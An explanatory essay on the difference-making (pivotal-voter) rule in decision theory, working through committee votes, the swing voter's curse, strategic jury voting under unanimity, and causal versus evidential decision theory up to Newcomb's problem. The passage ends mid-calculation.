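# Judging a decision only by the cases in which your answer makes a difference

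## The rule and why it seems obvious

The difference-making rule is for people who must choose without knowing what situation they are in. They ignore every case in which the result would be the same whatever they answered, and choose the answer that is best in the remaining cases. An answer is decisive (economists say "pivotal") if it changes the result, given what everyone else answers, so following the rule means answering as if you knew your answer was decisive. Economists use the rule to analyse elections, juries and auctions, and it is closely related to the sure-thing principle in decision theory. It is sound advice for most voters, jurors and bidders, but it can fail when several deciders are so similar that they will all give the same answer.

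Suppose you sit on a committee of three that must choose between A and B by majority vote, with no abstentions. One option is right, and all you know is that A is right with probability 70%. The second member is a partisan who always votes A. The third is an expert who knows which option is right and votes for it.

Voting B is better, even though A is probably right. If A is right, the partisan and the expert both vote for it, and A wins whatever you do. Your vote makes a difference only when the other two split, which happens only when B is right. If you vote A, A always gets two votes, and the committee is right 70% of the time. If you vote B, your vote cancels the partisan's and leaves the decision to the expert, so the committee is always right.

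### Why the other cases cancel

In decision theory, an act is something you can do, such as voting A. A state is a full description of whatever you are uncertain about, including other people's answers. An act and a state together produce an outcome, whose utility is a number for how strongly you prefer it. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by each state's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* includes the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in either weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it.

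In symbols, with $P(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ and $u(a,s)$ for the utility of act $a$ in that state:

$$U(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* labels this Savage's equation, after the statistician Leonard Savage, who built a theory of rational choice around it in 1954. To compare two acts, subtract one sum from the other:

$$U(a)-U(b)=\sum_s P(s)\,[u(a,s)-u(b,s)]$$

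Each state now contributes one term. For the walker, rain contributes 0.6 × (5 − 0) = 3 in favour of the umbrella and sunshine contributes 0.4 × (5 − 10) = −2, for a total of 1. Both states affect the walker's total, but on the committee, where a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, only one state affects the total.

| | A is right (70%) | B is right (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
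| You vote A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| You vote B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Gain from voting B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The first column's term is zero whether that column is 70% or 99% likely. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) gives the general rule that only the states in which outcomes differ affect preferences between acts.

It takes one more step to get from "ignore the equal states" to "suppose that your answer matters". Write $D$ for the set of states in which the two acts have different outcomes. Provided $D$ has some probability, the difference becomes

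$$U(a)-U(b)=P(D)\sum_{s\in D}P(s\mid D)\,[u(a,s)-u(b,s)]$$

where $P(s\mid D)$ is the probability of $s$ on the supposition that one of the states in $D$ is the true one. The factor $P(D)$ is positive, so it changes the size of the difference and never its sign. You can therefore reason as though $D$ were certain. A voter with one chance in a million of being decisive should vote the same way as a voter with one chance in two, as long as both would draw the same conclusions from being decisive.

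A state cancels only if everything you care about, not just who wins, is the same however you vote. Suppose you like siding with the partisan, and the pleasure is worth 0.5 to you whoever wins. Voting A is now worth 1.5 if A is right and 0.5 if B is right, an expected utility of 1.2, against 1 for voting B, so you should vote A. The rule of looking only at the state in which your vote decides the result is for people who care about nothing but the result. If you followed it here, you would compare 0.5 with 1 and vote B.

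### The sure-thing principle and the swing voter

Savage introduced his own version with a story. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the coming presidential election relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, gives the general form, lightly paraphrased from Savage: if you prefer one act to another when you know that an event has happened, and also when you know that it has not, you should prefer it when you know nothing about the event. Savage wrote that no other principle of decision outside logic "finds such ready acceptance".

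P2, the postulate in Savage's formal theory, is closer to cancelling equal columns. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain it with a race between three horses. You can choose a bet that pays $100 if horse A wins or one that pays $100 if horse B wins. If a $100 payout for horse C is then added to both bets, your preference must stay the same under P2, because C pays the same either way. Pawitan and Lee complain that the businessman is a poor illustration of P2, since he compares two acts and P2 involves four. They class his reasoning as dominance, the principle that you should prefer an act whose consequences are better in every state.

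The two ideas are closer than the complaint suggests. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) proved that P2 is equivalent to a form of reasoning by cases, for anyone whose preferences rank all the acts consistently. Someone reasoning this way divides the possibilities into separate cases and, for each case, compares the two acts there while giving them identical outcomes everywhere else. If one act is at least as good in every such comparison, it is at least as good overall. Anyone with consistent preferences who accepts this reasoning is therefore committed to ignoring shared outcomes, and vice versa.

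P2 has always had opponents. The best-known objection comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn. You can have $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. If both options are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people prefer the gamble. Yet in each choice tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, and if you ignore those tickets the two choices are identical. People who choose this way often explain that it is worse to end up with nothing when you could have had a sure $2,400. According to Pawitan and Lee, Savage corrected his own reaction to the example and kept the postulate. This dispute is about attitudes to risk,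 whereas the difficulty with near-identical deciders would remain for someone who had no feelings about risk.

Economists who study voting reached the rule by different reasoning. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, define a swing voter as someone whose vote determines the outcome of an election. They argue that such a voter must consider both private information and "what must be true about the world if the agent's action matters". This goes further than Savage's example of the businessman, who learns nothing about the property by asking what he would do in each case. Other people's votes reflect what they know, so supposing that your vote is decisive gives you evidence, and in the committee example that evidence is conclusive that B is right.

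### What the subtraction takes for granted

The formula contains a silent assumption. The weight $P(s)$ is the same in both sums, which means that each state is just as probable if you do $a$ as if you do $b$. Suppose that it is not, and write $P_a(s)$ and $P_b(s)$ for the two probabilities. A state whose outcome has the same utility $u(s)$ under either act now contributes

$$[P_a(s)-P_b(s)]\,u(s)$$

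and this need not be zero. The outcomes are equal and the state still bears on the choice, because your act affects how much weight the state should have.

The mistake is easy to see in an extreme case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely.

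The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a version based on Savage's own story, which Pearl retells. In it, the election is for mayor, and the businessman believes that buying the property would help the Democrat, whom he expects to be a disaster for the city. To use invented numbers, suppose a Democratic win is worth −100 to him and a Republican win 0, the property brings a profit of 1 in either case, and buying raises the Democrat's chances from 40% to 50%. Whoever wins, he is better off by 1 for having bought. But buying has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × 1 = −49, while not buying has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−100) = −40. Without the profit, the two acts have equal outcomes in both states. A businessman who ignored every state with equal outcomes would then have no states left to consider and would call himself indifferent, even though buying would lower his expected utility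 by 10.

*The Sure Thing* makes the related point that Savage's principle, though people accept it quickly, is not a principle of logic and can fail. To fix this, Jeffrey confined it to states that are independent of the acts. Pearl considers that far too strict and would exclude only states that the act causally influences. Their disagreement reflects the one between evidential decision theory, the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done, and causal decision theory, the view that you should choose the act whose effects you expect to be best. The disagreement doesn't matter for the committee, because your vote neither affects nor gives evidence about which option is right, and your colleagues would vote as they do whatever you did.

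### Two readings of "makes a difference"

The discussion so far has assumed that only one person is in your position. When several people are, "makes a difference" can mean two things. On the single-answer reading, your answer makes a difference if changing it alone would change the result. On the shared-answer reading, it makes a difference if the result depends on what people like you answer.

Enlarge the committee to five: the expert, and four people who each know only that A is right with probability 70%. Suppose all four vote A. Then A wins in either state, and none of the four could prevent it, since A would still have three votes without theirs. On the single-answer reading, nobody's vote among the four ever matters and both states drop out. Taken together, though, the four control the result completely. The committee is right 70% of the time if they all vote A and 30% of the time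 if they all vote B, so on the shared-answer reading both states count. (They would do better still to split two and two, which would leave the decision to the expert, but four people with the same evidence and no chance to talk cannot easily arrange that.)

Feddersen and Pesendorfer give an example in which the two readings conflict more sharply. The status quo is the better candidate with probability 90%. At least one voter knows which candidate is better and votes for that candidate, but the uninformed voters do not know how many informed voters there are. If all the uninformed vote for the status quo, any one of them can be decisive only when somebody has voted for the alternative, which happens only when the alternative is better. Each of them therefore has reason to vote for the alternative. But if they all did, each would prefer to vote for the status quo. Each step holds the other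 votes fixed, and advice that is right for one uninformed voter is wrong if they all follow it. In the example, the uninformed voters avoid this problem by abstaining.

Game theorists generally have the single-answer reading in mind. It is the natural reading when people make up their minds separately, since changing my vote does not change my neighbour's.

### What it takes for the rule to be coherent

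A coherent rule, as I use the term here, meets two requirements. First, it takes into account every case that bears on the choice. A case can bear on the choice because the acts have different outcomes in it, or because they give it different probabilities. Second, the rule agrees with the plan you would have made beforehand. A policy is a rule, chosen in advance, for what to answer in each situation, and everyone in that situation follows it. The plan you would have made is the policy with the highest expected value before anyone learns anything, which economists call "ex ante optimal".

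On the committee of three, the rule meets both requirements. The state you ignore has the same outcome and the same probability however you vote, and if you had planned your vote the day before, you would have compared 70% with 100% and chosen B. The committee of five is a harder case for the rule. If all four uninformed members vote B, none of them can improve the outcome by switching alone, and none has overlooked anything, given how the others vote. But no one planning for the group would choose a policy that is right 30% of the time over one that is right 70% of the time.

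Some philosophers would deny that a choice must agree with the advance plan to be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to act a certain way but irrational to act that way when the moment comes. On this view, a conflict with the advance plan concerns how the person should prepare, and the act may still be rational.

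The dispute becomes pressing when the deciders are copies, meaning that they and their situations are so similar that they are certain or nearly certain to give the same answer. Cases in which one copy's answer would change the result, given the others' answers, may then never arise. If each copy still chooses as though such a case had arisen, together they can produce the worst result available to them.

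## Working out what is true if your answer matters: votes, juries and auctions

To apply the difference-making rule to a vote, a voter first makes a specific assumption about how everyone else will vote, given what each of them knows. The voter then identifies the combinations of other people's votes in which their own vote would decide the result. They work out how probable the relevant facts are if one of those combinations has occurred, and vote for the option that is best on those probabilities.

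Suppose three jurors are trying a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror privately sees a piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, independently of what the others see. Yours points to innocence, and you expect the other two to vote as their evidence points. If two votes are enough to convict, yours matters only when the other two disagree. That happens 32% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so it isn't evidence either way, and you should follow your own evidence. If conviction takes all three votes, yours matters only when both of the others vote to convict, which happens with 64% of guilty defendants and 4% of innocent ones. The odds of guilt are then 16 to 1. Your own evidence cuts them to 4 to 1, so if your vote matters, the defendant is probably guilty even though your evidence points to innocence.

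Write $G$ and $I$ for guilt and innocence, $t$ for your signal and $D$ for the event that your vote is decisive. If your signal and the other votes are independent given the truth, then

$$\frac{P(G\mid t,D)}{P(I\mid t,D)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(t\mid G)}{P(t\mid I)}\times\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid I)}$$

The last ratio measures the evidence a juror gains from supposing that their vote is decisive. It would equal 1 if the other jurors tossed coins, because their votes would then have no connection with the truth.

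Strategic voting means voting on these odds and not on your own evidence alone. The other voters may be strategic too, so you cannot simply assume that they follow their signals. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that passes the single-change test, meaning that nobody would do better by changing only their own answer. Three jurors who follow their signals are in equilibrium if two votes convict, but not if conviction takes three votes and a juror is willing to convict on a 75% probability of guilt.

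### The swing voter's curse

Bidders at auctions have to make the same inference. Suppose three firms bid for an oil lease that is worth 100 to any of them. None of them knows this, and each has an estimate that is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120. The estimates are right on average, but if each firm bids its estimate, the highest estimate wins, and the average winning bid is about 113. This overpayment is the winner's curse, after which Feddersen and Pesendorfer named their own result. They explain that because a bid matters only if it wins, a bidder should consider what the lease is likely to be worth if its bid is the highest, and bid less accordingly.

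Feddersen and Pesendorfer began with the 1994 election in Illinois, where 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed constitutional amendment, although the amendment came first on the ballot. The trouble of getting to the polls cannot explain the gap, since the people who skipped the amendment were already there. Their explanation is that voters who know little can do better by leaving the choice to voters who know more, even when voting takes no effort.

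In their model, two candidates stand for election and one of them is better. Partisans always vote for their own candidate. Independents want the better candidate to win, and some of them know who that is. A coin toss settles a tie. Nobody knows exactly how many people will vote, so every vote has some chance of being decisive. An uninformed independent can change the result only if the other votes are tied or either candidate is exactly one vote behind.

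The central proposition is about an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for one candidate and voting for the other. Such a voter strictly prefers to abstain. The tied elections cancel out for someone who is indifferent, which leaves

$$U(\text{vote})-U(\text{abstain})=\tfrac14\sum_{z}P(z)\,[R(z)-W(z)]$$

where $z$ is the identity of the better candidate, $R(z)$ is the probability that the better candidate is exactly one vote behind, and $W(z)$ is the probability that the worse candidate is. Informed independents always vote for the better candidate. The worse candidate should therefore be the likelier of the two to need one more vote, and a vote cast blindly is more likely to rescue the wrong person.

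The idea is right, but the original proof fails. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment on the article, credit Bahar Leventoglu with finding the mistake. The proof relies on the better candidate always having more support than the worse one, but the model implies only that a given candidate has more support when better than when worse. Suppose 36% of the electorate are partisans of candidate 0, 28% are partisans of candidate 1, and 3.6% are informed independents. If candidate 1 is better and everyone else abstains, candidate 1 still trails by 31.6% to 36%, so $R$ is larger than $W$ and one of the terms in the sum is positive.

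Fey and Kim's new proof uses the voter's indifference, which determines how probable it must be that each candidate is the better one. At those probabilities, the case with more mistaken votes has less weight among the one-vote races, and the whole sum is negative. The other results in the article did not depend on the faulty step.

In a large electorate, some uninformed independents vote to offset the larger group of partisans, and the rest abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with the percentages above, in an electorate where 36% are independents and one independent in ten is informed. Uninformed independents making up 8% of the electorate vote for candidate 1, which cancels the larger partisan group's lead, and the other uninformed independents, about 24% of the electorate, abstain. The informed independents, 3.6% of the electorate, then decide the election, and the better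 candidate almost always wins. In a large enough electorate, the uninformed independents' prior beliefs about the candidates hardly matter, because what they can infer from being decisive outweighs those beliefs.

This result depends on the independents wanting the same thing. In *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005), some independents want the worse candidate to win, as when supporters of a rival party vote for the least qualified contender in an open primary. The curse then applies only to the larger group of independents. In some equilibria, the wrong candidate almost certainly wins in one of the two cases, leaving as many as two thirds of the electorate dissatisfied.

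Votes may also matter when an election isn't close. In *The Marginal Voter's Curse*, Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014) cite evidence that US presidents who win by larger margins pursue more major policy changes. If margins affect policy, nearly every vote makes a small difference, and a voter who thinks only about ties ignores most of the cases that count. Uninformed voters still abstain in their model, for a related reason. At 60 votes to 40, one more vote for the leading party raises its share by 0.4 percentage points, while one more for the trailing party lowers the leading party's share by 0.6. Since the better party tends to lead, an uninformed vote does more harm than good on average. When votes matter both by deciding the winner and by changing the margin, voters in very large elections behave as they would if only the margin mattered.

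### Twelve jurors who must all agree

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the same reasoning to juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. They showed that strategic jurors can undermine the usual argument for unanimity, which is that it protects the innocent even though it lets some of the guilty go.

In a simple example, twelve jurors have signals that are 80% accurate, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and any vote to acquit leads to an acquittal. If all the jurors follow their signals, the jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability 0.2¹², about four times in a billion. It also acquits 93% of guilty defendants, since a single misleading signal is enough. Feddersen makes the same point in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, where he says that jurors who naively vote this way under unanimity would almost always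 acquit guilty people.

The vote of a juror whose signal points to innocence matters only if the other eleven all vote to convict, which means that all eleven have guilty signals. Each guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and her own divides them by 4, so the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. With any reasonable level of caution, she should vote to convict. The same is true of every other juror with an innocent signal, so following your signal is not an equilibrium.

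Nor can they all vote to convict regardless. Eleven votes to convict would then be certain whatever the truth, being decisive would carry no information, and a juror with an innocent signal would put the probability of guilt at 20%. In equilibrium, jurors with guilty signals vote to convict, and jurors with innocent signals vote to convict with some probability $x$. As $x$ rises, eleven votes to convict become weaker evidence, until a juror with an innocent signal no longer minds which way she votes. If jurors want to convict only when guilt is at least 90% probable, which is odds of 9 to 1, this happens when

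$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\left(\frac{0.8+0.2x}{0.2+0.8x}\right)^{11}=9$$

The fraction in brackets is how many times more likely a juror is to vote to convict a guilty defendant than an innocent one. The solution is $x\approx 0.58$, so jurors who think the defendant is probably innocent vote to convict more than half the time.

The result is different when a jury needs only seven votes out of twelve to convict. If the others follow their signals, a decisive juror infers six guilty signals and five innocent ones. Her own guilty signal would make the odds of guilt 16 to 1, enough to convict, and her own innocent signal would make them even. She should therefore follow her signal too, which makes it an equilibrium for all the jurors to follow theirs.

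| Votes needed and how jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 12, all follow their signals (not an equilibrium) | 4 in a billion | 93% |
| 12, equilibrium | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7, all follow their signals (equilibrium) | 0.4% | 2% |

Unanimity does worse on both counts. Making the jury larger does not help either. Under the same assumptions, a unanimous jury of six convicts about 0.5% of innocent defendants and a jury of twelve convicts 0.7%, and the figure approaches 0.8% as the jury grows without limit. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the name "Jury Paradox" for the fact that this risk never shrinks to zero. Under the non-unanimous rules, a large enough jury is almost always right.

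The million-to-one inference depends heavily on the signals being independent. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that this is the standard assumption, and that unanimity is less trustworthy where someone may have captured the judges. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has bribed the other eleven jurors to convict whatever the evidence, and that they otherwise follow their signals. A juror with an innocent signal should then put the odds of guilt at about 2.4 to 1, which is too low to convict at a 90% standard of proof. I would therefore put much more weight on the general lesson, that being decisive is evidence, than on the figure of 4¹⁰. Still, in the laboratory experiments of Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, many subjects voted to convict against their own signals under unanimity.

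### Hung juries and talking first

Real juries differ from the model in two ways. In 49 American states, according to Povilonis (2026), a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise it hangs. Jurors also talk before they vote. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added each of these features to the model separately. He showed that with either one, following your signal is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer mistaken verdicts than any other rule.

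The possibility of a mistrial changes the inference for the jury of twelve. Your vote now matters both when the other eleven all vote to convict and when they all vote to acquit. In either case, joining them produces a verdict and opposing them hangs the jury. The others are almost certainly right, so you want to join them, and your own signal is the best clue to how they are voting. If it points to innocence, eleven votes to acquit are four times as likely as eleven votes to convict, so you should vote to acquit unless a mistrial is more than four times as bad when the defendant is guilty as when the defendant is innocent.

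The reply works, but without discussion among the jurors about 93% of trials would hang, because all twelve signals agree only about 7% of the time. Reaching a verdict would take about 15 trials on average. A defence of unanimity as people practise it therefore has to rest largely on jurors talking to each other.

Coughlan models discussion among jurors as a straw poll before the real vote. The jurors cast nonbinding votes and see the totals. If they would all agree on a verdict given the same evidence, none of them has a reason to mislead the others, and honest reporting followed by a well-informed vote is an equilibrium under any voting rule.

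If jurors have different standards of proof, the difference-making rule applies again in the straw poll, because a juror's report matters only if it changes the verdict. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) describes a jury of three in which two cautious jurors will convict only if all three signals point to guilt, while the third will convict if at least one does. Suppose the third juror's signal points to innocence and conviction requires unanimity. His report can change the verdict only if both of the others have guilty signals. In that case he wants a conviction and can get it by falsely reporting a guilty signal.

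Uncertainty about the other jurors' standards can make honesty worthwhile again, but only under some voting rules. If a majority can convict, the third juror's lie might also persuade two jurors with standards as low as his own to convict when all three signals point to innocence, which he does not want. With 80% accurate signals, honest reporting is an equilibrium by Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formulas if the chance that any given juror is cautious is between about 36% and 64%. Under unanimity he can lie without that risk, because he can still block the conviction with his own vote. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, under unanimity, jurors will share everything they know only if it is common knowledge that they always agree about what the evidence warrants. Talking before the vote therefore makes the unanimity rule work when jurors have the same standard of proof, but a court cannot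 count on that.

Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, find that when voters can communicate in any form, not just through a straw poll, every voting rule except unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. Without communication, the possible outcomes can depend on the rule. In one of their examples, four jurors have signals that are 75% accurate. Two of them will convict at a 40% probability of guilt, and the other two require 60%. If conviction takes two votes, there is an equilibrium in which the first three jurors follow their signals and the fourth, one of the stricter pair, always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts whenever at least two of the first three have guilty signals. If conviction takes three votes, the same result would require the fourth juror always to vote to convict. But his vote would be decisive only when exactly two of the others had guilty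 signals, and if his own signal was innocent, he would then put the probability of guilt at 50% and vote to acquit.

Gerardi and Yariv prove that talk removes such differences by having the jurors settle on a verdict during their discussion and then all vote for it. Unless the rule requires unanimity, one dissenting vote would change nothing, so nobody has a reason to dissent. Whether jurors report their evidence honestly depends on how the discussion turns evidence into a verdict, which can be the same whatever the voting rule.

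### When nobody is decisive

Their construction is harmless if the discussion reached a sensible verdict. But the fact that a lone dissenter changes nothing can also support terrible outcomes. Suppose seven of twelve votes are enough to convict, and all twelve jurors vote to convict whatever their signals. They convict every innocent defendant, but no juror could change a verdict by switching alone, so this too passes the single-change test and is a Nash equilibrium.

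The difference-making rule has nothing to offer these jurors, because the probability that any of them is decisive is zero, and

$$P(G\mid D)=\frac{P(G\text{ and }D)}{P(D)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

is undefined. Expected utility is no more helpful, since every vote leads to the same verdict and is therefore as good as any other.

One way to ensure that no vote is certain to be irrelevant is to make the number of voters uncertain, as in the swing voter's curse. Herrera and colleagues do the same, remarking that a known number of voters is unrealistic and produces "pathological equilibria". That is reasonable for an election, but the size of a jury is known.

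Another remedy is to rule out weakly dominated votes. A vote is weakly dominated if some other vote is at least as good whatever the others do, and better in at least one case. This works well when people know what they want. If all twelve jurors knew that the defendant was innocent, voting to convict would be weakly dominated, because it could never help and might do harm. The remedy works less well when jurors have only a signal. Suppose five of the others always acquit and the remaining six follow their signals. You are decisive only if all six have guilty signals, and then you should vote to convict even if your own signal points to innocence. A vote to convict is therefore not weakly dominated, and the equilibrium in which everyone convicts survives. Gerardi and Yariv show that their own result also survives this restriction, provided no juror favours one verdict regardless of the evidence.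 That is reassuring about their result, but it also shows that the restriction excludes very little.

The more powerful repair is to assume that everyone occasionally votes the wrong way by mistake. Every combination of votes then has some probability, so the rule always has something to condition on. In the committee of five, A is right with probability 70%, yet all four uninformed members voting B was an equilibrium. Suppose the other three uninformed members each vote A by mistake 1% of the time, while the expert never errs. Your vote is then decisive after one mistake if A is right, but only after two if B is right. Given that you are decisive, the odds that A is right are about 231 to 1, so you should switch to A.

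The same slips also upset the equilibrium in which all four vote A, because a decisive voter should then conclude, at odds of about 42 to 1, that B is right. The equilibrium that survives is the even split, which leaves the decision to the expert. Such a good plan could be expected to pass the test, because Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that the best plan available to voters with a common interest is always an equilibrium.

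The advice, however, depends on who makes the mistakes. In the earlier example, twelve jurors all intend to convict and seven votes are enough. You have a guilty signal and will vote to convict only if guilt is at least 90% probable. Your vote is decisive only if five of the other eleven jurors voted to acquit by mistake.

| Who slips more often | Probability of guilt if you are decisive | Your vote |
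|---|---|---|
| Nobody: slips are unrelated to signals | 80% | Acquit |
| Jurors with guilty signals, twice as often | 97% | Convict |
| Jurors with innocent signals, twice as often | 35% | Acquit |

Making the slips rarer does not help, because these percentages are nearly the same whether jurors slip once in a thousand votes or once in a billion. Only the relative frequencies of the different slips matter. One can argue for some patterns over others. For instance, a juror with an innocent signal who intends to convict is acting against her own evidence, so she might well be more likely to waver. But that is an assumption about psychology that has to come from outside the rule.

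Slips also don't always remove a bad equilibrium. Suppose conviction requires all twelve votes and everyone always votes to acquit. If slips are unrelated to signals, a juror learns nothing about the defendant from eleven accidental votes to convict. With only her own guilty signal to go on, she puts the probability of guilt at 80%, which is below her standard for conviction, so she still votes to acquit. Every defendant goes free, even when all twelve jurors have guilty signals.

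## When the other cases may be left out: causal and evidential decision theory

The student won't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He compares the outcomes correctly but still gets the wrong answer. Suppose he values passing at 100 and the effort of studying at −10. He has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 50% chance if he doesn't.

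| | He passes | He fails | Chance of passing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He studies | 90 | −10 | 90% | 80 |
| He doesn't study | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50 |

Studying leaves him 10 worse off in either column, yet its expected utility is 30 higher.

A little algebra separates the cost of studying from its effect on his chances. Write $P(s\mid a)$ for the probability of state $s$ given that you do act $a$. The expected utility of $a$ is then

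$$V(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

Subtract the same expression for act $b$. Then add and subtract $\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(b,s)$, which is what $b$'s outcomes would be worth at $a$'s probabilities. Rearranging gives

$$V(a)-V(b)=\underbrace{\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,[u(a,s)-u(b,s)]}_{\text{outcome sum}}+\underbrace{\sum_s [P(s\mid a)-P(s\mid b)]\,u(b,s)}_{\text{probability sum}}$$

The outcome sum compares what the two acts would give you in each state. The probability sum is what you gain or lose because the states have different probabilities under the two acts. For the student, the outcome sum is −10 and the probability sum is (0.9 − 0.5) × 100 = 40, for a total of 30.

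Someone who follows the difference-making rule looks only at the outcome sum, so they miss whatever a state with equal outcomes adds to the probability sum.

### Choosing the states

The student can keep the rule if he describes the possibilities differently. Whether he passes is partly a result of what he does, so each possibility should instead specify whether he would pass if he studied and whether he would pass if he didn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he would pass either way, a 40% chance that he would pass only if he studied, and a 10% chance that he would fail either way. Studying leaves him 10 worse off in the first and last cases and 90 better off in the middle one, so its expected benefit is 0.4 × 90 − 0.6 × 10 = 30. The answer is the same as before, but the calculation no longer needs a term for a change in probabilities, because studying doesn't change which of the three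 cases he is in.

The philosopher David Lewis built his version of causal decision theory on states like these. He called them dependency hypotheses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as maximally specific propositions about how the things you care about depend causally on your present acts. If $k$ stands for a dependency hypothesis, the causal expected utility of an act is

$$U(a)=\sum_k P(k)\,u(a,k)$$

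Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, let $k$ be a full description of everything outside your influence, and averaged over the things you can influence, $c$, within each $k$:

$$U(a)=\sum_k P(k)\sum_c P(c\mid k,a)\,u(a,k,c)$$

In both versions the weight $P(k)$ is the same for every act, so the comparison between two acts is

$$U(a)-U(b)=\sum_k P(k)\,[u(a,k)-u(b,k)]$$

There is no probability sum, and a causal decision theorist can ignore every $k$ in which the acts have equal outcomes.

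Evidential decision theorists use $V$, with its conditional probabilities, whether or not the act can influence the states. If doing $a$ would be evidence for $k$, they count that evidence, so the probability sum may be nonzero even if the act has no effect on $k$.

Evidential theorists evaluate an act as though they had learned that they were doing it, and causal theorists as though they were bringing it about. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, since typically only rich people buy them, but buying one makes you poorer. Fusco adds that if you are certain an act has no influence on a state, supposing that you bring the act about does not change the state's probability.

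In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) draws the distinction in statistical terms. The evidential quantity is the average utility of the people who actually do $a$. The causal quantity is the average utility the whole population would have if an outside intervention made everyone do $a$. In Sjölander's models, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. To represent an intervention, you replace the equation for the act with a fixed value. The act's usual causes stay as they were, but they no longer have any connection with what people do.

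### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Someone has already predicted your choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if they predicted that you would take just that box. Whichever you choose, the prediction is 99% likely to be right, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box.

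| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty | Chance of the million, given your choice | Evidential expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 99% | $990,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more in each column, so the outcome sum is $1,000 in favour of taking both. The probability sum is (0.01 − 0.99) × $1,000,000, or $980,000 against it. Causal theorists count only the outcome sum, so they take both boxes. Evidential theorists add the probability sum, which makes taking both worse by $979,000, so they take one.

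The connection with the difference-making rule is clearer if the transparent box is empty. Whatever the predictor did, your two choices then have the same outcome, so someone who ignores cases in which the choice makes no difference has nothing left to compare. A causal theorist agrees that you should be indifferent, but an evidential theorist would still pay up to $980,000 to be a person who leaves the empty box.

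The predictor can be much less accurate. If each prediction is right with probability $R$, then by the evidential calculation taking both boxes lowers the expected winnings from the million by $(2R-1)\times\$1{,}000{,}000$, which exceeds the extra $1,000 whenever $R$ is above 50.05%. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, describes a game show whose producers use software to predict contestants' choices from their social media accounts, and are right only 51% of the time. The sure prize is $10,000, and one door is still worth $510,000 by the evidential calculation, compared with $500,000 for both. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that because modest accuracy is enough, somebody could set up a Newcomb problem using ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose.

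The evidential argument for taking one box depends on the predictor being accurate about each group of choosers separately. According to Fusco, Robert Stalnaker saw no mystery in a predictor who was right 90% of the time when he first met the problem, because nearly everyone would take both boxes and the predictor could safely predict that everyone would. But then the opaque box is always empty. The chance of a million is zero whichever choice you make, so evidential theorists take both boxes as well.

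You can also make the probability sum vanish by changing the states. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set out a second table, in which the columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". With a 99% predictor these columns have the same probabilities whatever you choose. The outcome sum is now

$$0.99\times(1{,}000-1{,}000{,}000)+0.01\times(1{,}001{,}000-0)=-979{,}000$$

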